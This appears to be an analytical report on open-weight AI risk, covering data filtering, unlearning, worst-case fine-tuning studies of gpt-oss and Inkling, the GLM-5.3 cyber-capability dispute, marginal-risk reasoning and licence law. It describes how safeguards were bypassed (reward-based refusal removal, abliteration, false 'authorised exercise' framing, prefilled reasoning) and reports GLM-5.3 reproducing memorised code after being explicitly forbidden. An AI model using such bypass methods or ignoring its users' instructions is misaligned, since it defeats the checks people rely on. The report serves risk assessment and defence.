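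*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the 10,000-step result is evidence that filtering itself makes a model tamper-resistant. Two sets of weights can produce the same answers and still respond differently to further training. By changing how the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model's weights were arranged, the researchers gave it the same apparent resistance as the filtered one, using little compute. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own. The filtered model still starts out without the dangerous knowledge, but the number of training steps it needs to acquire that knowledge may depend heavily on the form of the weights.

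### Supplying the missing information

Filtering fails when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself.

Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

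O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could read the same information without the model. This limits the harm the model adds when the answer is in a single abstract, but it is less reassuring if a more capable model can combine dozens of papers into a plan the person could not have worked out alone.

### Later experiments

Most later studies filter out a harmless subject such as medicine as a stand-in for weapons, because small models know too little about weapons for researchers to measure what filtering removes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge either by deleting whole documents or by deleting only the medical words and phrases. With the second method, an article about farming can stay in the data without its paragraph on disease.

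Removing words and phrases worked far better than filtering out whole documents. The largest model trained with words and phrases removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods had more effect on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

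In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the deleted documents as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they adjusted the weights once to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on to perform as well as an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
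|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text the model saw in pretraining. These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answers questions correctly. A model may get better at predicting papers partly by picking up their style.

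All of these models are small compared with leading open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found a version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, which is larger. They add that such results are hard to compare because model cards often don't report how much data developers removed.

### Removing knowledge without starting again

A developer that already has an unfiltered model may not want to pay for a second pretraining run. Unlearning, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model, is cheaper but easy to reverse. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model to imitate one trained without the unwanted material, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. The first model still relearned the material quickly, while a model trained from random starting weights to imitate the same outputs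 learned it slowly. The original weights had evidently kept knowledge that no longer appeared in the outputs, which explains why unlearning is easy to reverse.

The developer can therefore suppress the knowledge in one model and then train a fresh model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so they would only need to add the unlearning step.

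Lee and colleagues also devised a cheaper version, called UNDO, that damages the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them entirely:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. A higher α makes the knowledge harder to recover but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results come from artificial tasks, such as removing Korean from a bilingual model with 100 million parameters.

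Developers can also confine a subject to a removable part of the model during pretraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted the biology part, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

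Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) built models of up to 5 billion parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When half of the training data had no labels, deleting modules worked better than filtering, but neither method removed the subjects thoroughly. On the deleted subjects, the modular model performed like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, and the filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through.

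### Biology and hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. Much of the knowledge specific to biological weapons fits this description. A model can lack detailed knowledge of virology and still write, reason and explain how cells work.

Hacking skill is harder to separate because it builds on ordinary programming. A model that understands a program well enough to repair a flaw understands much of what an attacker needs. GLM-5.3 wrote its Firefox attacks by relying on its ability to read and write code, an ability its developer would hardly want to remove. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise notes that strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work and also useful for cyberattacks.

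Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity result need not contradict this, because their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers and the model still learned from a large collection of general code. They measured how well the model predicted security papers, not whether it could break into a computer. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

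In its July 2026 post, Thinking Machines calls separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence an open research question. The company says that a capable model may be able to work out what a filter removed, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to distinguish from ordinary technical knowledge to remove cleanly. It still considers the early evidence strong enough to justify more work.

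The protein experiments give mixed evidence on whether models can work out what they haven't seen. Maiwald and colleagues found that a model generally needed data from a viral family to predict that family's sequences well. But when they trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. Tests on small models also can't show what a much better reasoner could reconstruct from textbooks.

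### What researchers and defenders lose

Filters also delete harmless documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Raising the threshold for deletion would keep more ordinary science in the training data, but also more dangerous material. Even an accurate filter removes facts with peaceful uses, so a vaccine researcher gets a less knowledgeable assistant.

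A developer that hosts its model can reduce this loss. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered version and giving trusted users the full one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database that only trusted users can access. Both arrangements require the developer to control access, so neither works for weights that anyone can download.

Researchers with open weights can restore the filtered knowledge, as an attacker could, by putting papers in the prompt or fine-tuning on their own data. Filtering therefore hinders researchers less than a self-destruction defence would.

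In cybersecurity, removing dangerous knowledge from a model could leave people less safe. Thinking Machines notes that open models could help defenders find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. If one developer removed hacking skill from its model, defenders who relied on it would lose that help, while attackers could switch to another model.

### Behaviour that a filter cannot remove

Most clauses in a behaviour specification concern how a model acts, and no set of documents contains all the dishonesty or unfairness it might learn. Two research groups, led by Maini and by Li, trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues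 think this applies to tendencies such as toxicity but not to specialised facts.

Developers do filter training data for some purposes other than preventing weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal information and sexually explicit or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Removing personal information can support a privacy clause, since the model can't repeat an address that was not in its training data, but it doesn't teach the model to keep a secret that a user reveals.

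Missing knowledge can also make a model less honest. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often invented answers to medical questions, and one listed cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. A developer therefore has to train the model to refuse or admit ignorance. After this training, models built with word-level filtering refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. If someone later removes the refusal training, the model will probably go back to inventing answers, because it never learned the medical knowledge.

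## Deciding on release as if the safeguards will be removed

A developer deciding whether to publish weights can't count on a behaviour specification to restrain the people most likely to do serious harm, because they can remove the refusals. Thinking Machines acknowledges in its post on Inkling that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release. The decision should depend on how much harm people could do with the model once the refusals are gone. Data filtering can keep some dangerous facts out of a model, but not everything an attacker could use.

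Developers have often tested the wrong version of the model when deciding on release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that reports on earlier open models, such as Google's original Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harms from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates show how the model will respond to a casual user. In worst-case testing, the developer acts as an attacker would, removing the refusals and sometimes training the model further in a dangerous skill, and then measures what the altered model can do.

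### Marginal risk and its baseline

A model with dangerous abilities may still add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the part the release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

Nobody can measure either term directly, so developers compare models' scores on tests of dangerous skills. The result depends on which models they choose as the baseline. Suppose a model with its safeguards removed completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The best model that anyone can download today completes 28%, and the best one available a year ago completed 10%. The release adds 2 percentage points compared with today's best model and 20 compared with last year's.

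Closed models complicate the choice. A hosted model's 45% completion rate on the same tasks is relevant only if attackers can easily get past its developer's filters and bans. If they can, the new release gives them nothing they lacked.

An open model can be riskier than a closed one with the same scores, because nobody can monitor or cut off a model running on a private machine. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, but that private AI agents could transform their work by helping with many tasks at once.

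### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues carried out the first detailed study of this kind, which OpenAI published on August 5, 2025, the day it released gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build an equivalent model from scratch. They then continued the reinforcement learning of gpt-oss-120b with the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

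To remove the refusals, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it questions from public and internal datasets. In early experiments it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to find a hidden string. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and a web browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

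The table shows how the specially trained versions compared with o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Questions on the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
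| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

OpenAI says the model stayed below o3. The evidence supports this well for hacking, but in biology the outside tests showed almost no difference between the two. The comparison mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its threshold for serious concern. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

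The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes a series of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and web browsing gave the model useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge and happened because the model mismanaged its time, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. General progress in AI agents could fix these problems without any more training in hacking.

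Some of the study's choices probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss, and others understated it. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same special training, and that training would have raised those models' worst-case scores. But the biology tests compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that complied with every request, to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent pieces. An attacker who can't get that much out of o3 gains more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests.

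An attacker might also do better than OpenAI. The training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model worked with basic tools. Wallace and colleagues didn't put back the biology data that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had seen roughly twice as much of that data, so restoring it might not have helped much.

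*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and reported that this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### Inkling and staged release

Thinking Machines credits OpenAI's approach in its assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small, released in July 2026. It fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects and on hacking. The company says these versions gave no new help in either area and remained comparable to existing open models.

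This test was less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but not training the models to be as dangerous as possible. Its post and the safety section of its model card also give conclusions without scores for the altered versions, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested weapons knowledge and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's unpublished specification. The company says the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models and, where they examined safeguards, found none meaningfully weaker than those models have. Matching those safeguards is a low bar, given how poorly DeepSeek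 V4 Pro did on the FORTRESS test.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. As well as comparing capabilities, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it:

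1. Trusted defenders use the model on the developer's servers, so that they can find and fix weaknesses early.
2. Approved defenders fine-tune it there to build protective tools, and approved researchers study its internal workings.
3. The public uses it under monitoring, which shows how people try to misuse it.
4. The developer publishes the weights.

If the public stage reveals a serious problem, the developer can stop before the last stage, the only irreversible one. Thinking Machines says the order isn't fixed and that some models may never reach the last stage. It hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should stop the process.

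Thinking Machines doesn't seem to have used these stages for public access to its first models. It announced Inkling-Small's weights and hosted fine-tuning on the same day (*Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026), and Inkling's model card gives a single release date and lists both forms of access. This is consistent with the company's judgement that defenders were already dealing with models at least as capable as these.

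Anthropic used the early stages for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help. When it announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights, but it expected other developers to reach the same level.

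### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify delaying the release of the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners had access in the meantime. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

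On September 29, Fasano and colleagues reported Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) gives their main figures in *GLM-5.3*. On known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, never did.

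In another trial, a human expert guided GLM-5.3 for less than an hour in total over one day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

These results show how much the choice of baseline matters. GLM-5.3 added almost nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but only trusted defenders could use Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 did add an ability that its predecessor GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, hadn't shown at all.

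Anthropic also tested the safeguards. Telling the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise got past them 64% of the time. Writing the beginning of its reasoning for it worked 92% of the time, and using an abliterated copy worked every time. The team's first attempt at abliteration cost about $4,400 in computing time and cut refusals on three standard tests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with almost no loss of ability. Other developers had posted abliterated versions within days of the release.

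The bypass rates measure only the model's willingness to help, because the simulation didn't run any code and so couldn't show whether the attacks would have worked. Anthropic adds that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. But outsiders can't abliterate Claude because its weights are private, so part of that contrast comes from hosting the model rather than from better safety training.

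The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. It called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and placed it about four months behind the American frontier, according to Blanco. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 to be similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

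The gap between open-weight and closed models had been closing before GLM-5.3 appeared. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

At the end of October, Pogorelec (2026) reported on tests by the company Irregular in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It refused none of the tasks, even though Irregular used the official release. As with gpt-oss, the model attempted attacks without anyone first removing its safety training. A refusal rate above 90% on general tests of harmful requests gave little indication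 of how the model would behave as a hacking agent.

Irregular also found that capability scores can partly reflect memorised code. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model recalled code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original code can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. In other tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code even after Irregular explicitly forbade it. Memory may have helped in Anthropic's V8 test too, since those flaws were already known, but it doesn't explain how GLM-5.3 found new flaws in a browser.

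Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded on October 6 in "The cyber risk discourse is broken". As Blanco summarises it, Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the level of ability associated with Mythos. But more than a month after the release, he saw little public evidence that anything had changed, and nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. He suggested that if Mythos itself had leaked as an open model, there would have been more incidents but the world would have been more or less fine. In Blanco's reading, this weakens the case for banning open models.

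Lambert's observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Lambert said that the real answer would take years and that he had much to learn about how cybersecurity works.

He also noted that, according to public information, most known AI-assisted attacks involved closed models. That may be partly because closed developers can search their traffic for abuse and publish what they find, which Z.ai can't do for private copies of GLM-5.3.

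**Commercial interests.** Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that compete with free downloads. According to an Axios report cited by Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. *When guardrails go wrong* likewise accuses closed developers of stepping up lobbying against competitors that have almost caught up with them.

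Z.ai has just as much at stake. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between its January stock market listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. They fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3. Lambert has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

CAISI does not sell models, and its assessment supports Anthropic's main claim about what GLM-5.3 can do. Those results also make it plausible that the release significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, as Anthropic further claims, but how much harm will follow is still unknown.

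### When each release justifies the next

Marginal-risk reasoning works well for a single release decision. If anyone can already download a model as dangerous as the new one, withholding the new one protects almost nobody and deprives legitimate users of it. The reasoning works less well over a series of releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it scores no more than 2 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. If the best score starts at 10, it can reach 30 after ten releases, even though no release added more than 2 points. The rule doesn't limit the number of releases, so it doesn't limit the total increase.

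Published assessments already rely on comparisons with earlier open models in this way. OpenAI reported that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. A year later, Thinking Machines observed that models at least as strong as Inkling in dangerous domains were already available to download. Both statements can be true while the dangerous capabilities of open models keep increasing. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in the gpt-oss study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases doesn't add up to a dangerous level.

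The baseline can also rise sharply with a single release. GLM-5.3 was a large step up from GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's tests, and any developer with a similar model can now argue that publishing it adds little risk. A release with a high marginal risk therefore lowers the calculated marginal risk of every comparable release after it.

A fixed threshold avoids this problem for the developer that adopts it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reached High capability would raise the same concern however many rival models had already reached it. But OpenAI's threshold doesn't apply to other developers, such as Z.ai. Once another company has published a model above the threshold, a developer that holds back loses users and prevents little additional harm, so it will be under pressure to raise the threshold. Developers could at least make the accumulated change visible by also comparing each new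 model with the open models that were available on a fixed earlier date.

Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare in June 2026, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to concentrate on securing their own systems and those of companies. Wallace and colleagues also called for investment in defences against biological and cyber threats, because they thought even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued.

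Delaying a release can be useful even if the weights eventually come out, because better defences lower the expected harm without changing the model. Anthropic's team used GLM-5.3 to write an exploit for one publicly known flaw at a cost of $20.40, so organisations that are slow to install security updates are exposed. Defenders had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Z.ai's delay accounted for two weeks of that.

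## What licences and acceptable use policies bind people to

A developer that publishes weights also chooses their licence terms. These range from a page of standard text that allows almost any use to a custom licence that prohibits dozens of uses and bans the removal of safeguards. How far these terms bind anyone depends mostly on copyright and contract law, neither of which fits model weights well.

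### What the main licences require

Use restrictions were common in early 2024. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. Together the policies contained 127 distinct restrictions. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but medical advice appeared in only eight and weapons in seven. Some policies also influenced training. Meta's safety training for Llama 2 targeted risks that corresponded to uses the model's licence prohibited, so the use policy partly served as a behaviour specification.

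Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow any use, and their main conditions apply to redistribution. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the full licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). Removing a model's refusals does not breach either licence.

Meta's own licence for Llama 4, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, incorporates a separate use policy, so a user who breaks the policy also breaches the licence. Meta may then terminate the agreement, which would require the user to stop using the model and delete it. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits crimes and also some lawful activities, such as military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. One clause prohibits any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions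 or other safety measures", so abliterating Llama 4 is a breach whatever the person's reason. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* had no such clause, but Meta had added one by the time it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) also list prohibited uses. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, prohibits using the model to give medical advice. Unlike the others, these licences require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to impose the same use restrictions on the next person.

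The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases open-weight models, has loosened its rule on safeguards twice. Under an early version of its Open Model License, users automatically lost their rights if they bypassed or weakened a safety guardrail. In October 2025, it made an exception for users who added "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025). A company could then replace a model's refusals with its own filter, but someone who removed the refusals and added nothing would probably lose the licence.

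In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published a new Open Model Agreement with no guardrail clause. The rights it grants are irrevocable, but they end if the user sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model or its output. NVIDIA's separate Community Model License still lists bypassing guardrails among its restrictions.

| Terms | Prohibited uses | Removing safeguards | Duties when passing on a copy |
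|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | None | Allowed | Include the licence text and keep the notices |
| Llama 4 licence | A long list in Meta's use policy | Prohibited | Include a notice naming the Llama licence |
| Responsible AI Licences | A list in the licence | Usually no separate rule | Impose the same use restrictions on the recipient |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Uses that conflict with NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms | Ends the licence unless the user adds a similar safeguard | Include the licence and a notice |
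| NVIDIA, April 2026 | None beyond trade and sanctions law | Allowed | Include the licence and keep the notices |

### The move to permissive terms

Meta has moved in the same direction as NVIDIA, releasing the 30-billion-parameter model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under what Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, called "a clean Apache 2.0 license". Willison had warned in April 2025 that Llama's "janky" licence was becoming a liability, because it was just limiting enough to make someone choose a competitive open model from Google, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba instead. In the same trend, OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and Z.ai used MIT for GLM-5.3. The older Llama models keep their original licences.

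The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also objects to use restrictions on principle, holding that an open-source licence can't discriminate against people or fields of work. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it accused Meta of "open washing". Llama 4's terms later gave critics another example, because they withhold rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. Meta describes the licence as permissive "with certain restrictions". Willison has passed on a theory that Meta insists on the open-source label because the EU's AI Act has special rules for open-source models.

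Use restrictions also create practical problems. Someone who builds a product from several models has to check each model's list of prohibited uses, and a ban on medical advice also applies to a clinic that would use the model responsibly. These problems might be acceptable if the restrictions gave developers a reliable way to stop misuse, but it is doubtful that they do.

### Does copyright protect the weights?

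Use restrictions have the most force when they limit a permission that people need, which for software is usually permission under copyright. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a competitor had copied files from free software for controlling model trains without keeping the notices that the licence required. A US appeals court held that these requirements were conditions on the right to copy, so ignoring them could be copyright infringement and not just a breach of contract. A copyright owner can sue anyone who infringes, including people who never agreed to the licence.

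Not every licence term counts as a condition of this kind. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) cites a 2010 ruling that breaching a term can be infringement if the term is connected to the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy or adapt. NVIDIA's old guardrail clause might meet that test, since removing refusals usually means making an altered copy of the model. A ban on giving medical advice has much less to do with copying, so a court might treat it as an ordinary contractual promise even if copyright protects the weights.

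Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, doubt that copyright protects model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without enough human creative control. People choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

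A developer could argue that copyright protects weights as it protects compiled software, since both are strings of ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software translates code that people wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. The developer could also point to its selection of training data, but US law protects a collection only if someone was creative in selecting or arranging it, and most developers collect their data by automated scraping and filtering. Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but users can switch to other software.

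Training a model to follow a written specification gives the developer more control over the result, but that control may be too indirect to support a claim of authorship. Henderson and Lemley discuss a similar case, in which researchers train a model to express a particular political viewpoint. They consider the researchers' control at least as indirect as that of someone who writes a prompt, and the Copyright Office doesn't usually treat prompting as authorship.

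Scholars have raised similar doubts under Canadian and EU law. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms when they wrote, so their view is a prediction. If they are right, nobody needs a copyright licence to use published weights, and even Apache 2.0's modest conditions lose their usual legal basis.

### Did the downloader agree to a contract?

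A contract can restrict what someone does with material that copyright doesn't protect, but only if that person agreed to it. Most US courts will enforce a website's terms if users had reasonable notice of them, for example through a conspicuous link. Meta and Stability AI go further by requiring people to click to accept the terms before downloading from their official repositories. But people regularly repost models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing.

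A claim for breach of a valid contract can still fail because federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. US appeals courts disagree about how far this pre-emption goes. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit took a different approach in 2022. The lyrics website Genius had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service, but Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. The court held that copyright law pre-empted the contract claim.

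In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further in X Corp. v. Bright Data, where X had sued a company for collecting and selling public posts against X's terms. He ruled that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" for material it didn't own. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it comes from the region where many AI companies would sue. NVIDIA's 2025 and 2026 agreements both send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California.

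Henderson and Lemley think bans on using a model to build competitors are the restrictions most likely to fail, partly because they may also violate competition law. Bans on harmful use have a better chance because, for example, a rule against impersonating people protects privacy and has little to do with copying.

A ban on removing safeguards falls somewhere between these. Its purpose is public safety, but it works by restricting changes to the weights, and copyright includes the right to control adaptations. The ban's closeness to copying would help a developer suing for copyright infringement and hurt one who has to rely on contract.

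### Second-hand copies and remedies

Suppose Ana clicks to accept the Llama 4 licence, edits the weights to remove the model's refusals and posts the result. Ben downloads it from her page without accepting any terms. If copyright protects the weights, Meta can sue Ben for infringement. If it doesn't, Meta probably has a contract claim against Ana and none against Ben, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it.

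A Responsible AI Licence would require Ana to impose the restrictions on Ben. If she does and he accepts, the restrictions can bind him too. If she leaves them out, she has broken her own agreement, but Ben still hasn't agreed to the restrictions.

Hosting companies can extend restrictions through their own contracts. Databricks, for example, makes its customers responsible for complying with the licences and use policies of the models it offers. A business that uses Llama through such a host has obligations to the host even if its obligations to Meta are uncertain.

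A developer that wins a copyright claim can seek damages and a court order for the infringer to stop. Contract damages normally compensate the developer for its own loss, which is hard to show when a scam or fake image harms someone else. Terminating the licence may achieve little if the user never needed a copyright licence to use the model. The user may still have promised to delete the model, but the developer would have to discover the breach and persuade a court to enforce the promise.

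Other US laws offer little help. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who break into computers, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 to exclude people who misuse material they may lawfully access. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to treat someone as a hacker for fine-tuning a model they already have in full. The Copyright Office has also said that bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, does not violate the ban on breaking digital locks.

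Licence terms can protect the developer even if they don't stop misuse. Under both NVIDIA agreements, a user must cover claims that third parties bring against NVIDIA over that user's use of the model.

### The case for taking the terms seriously

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that some terms may be enforceable, especially against a user who clicked to accept them and in a court that follows ProCD. An example might be a company that accepted Meta's terms, used Llama to impersonate real people, and was sued under the clause prohibiting impersonation. The restriction has little to do with copying, the company agreed to it, and a judge would have good policy reasons to enforce it. Private terms can also restrict some harmful speech that the US government can't constitutionally ban.

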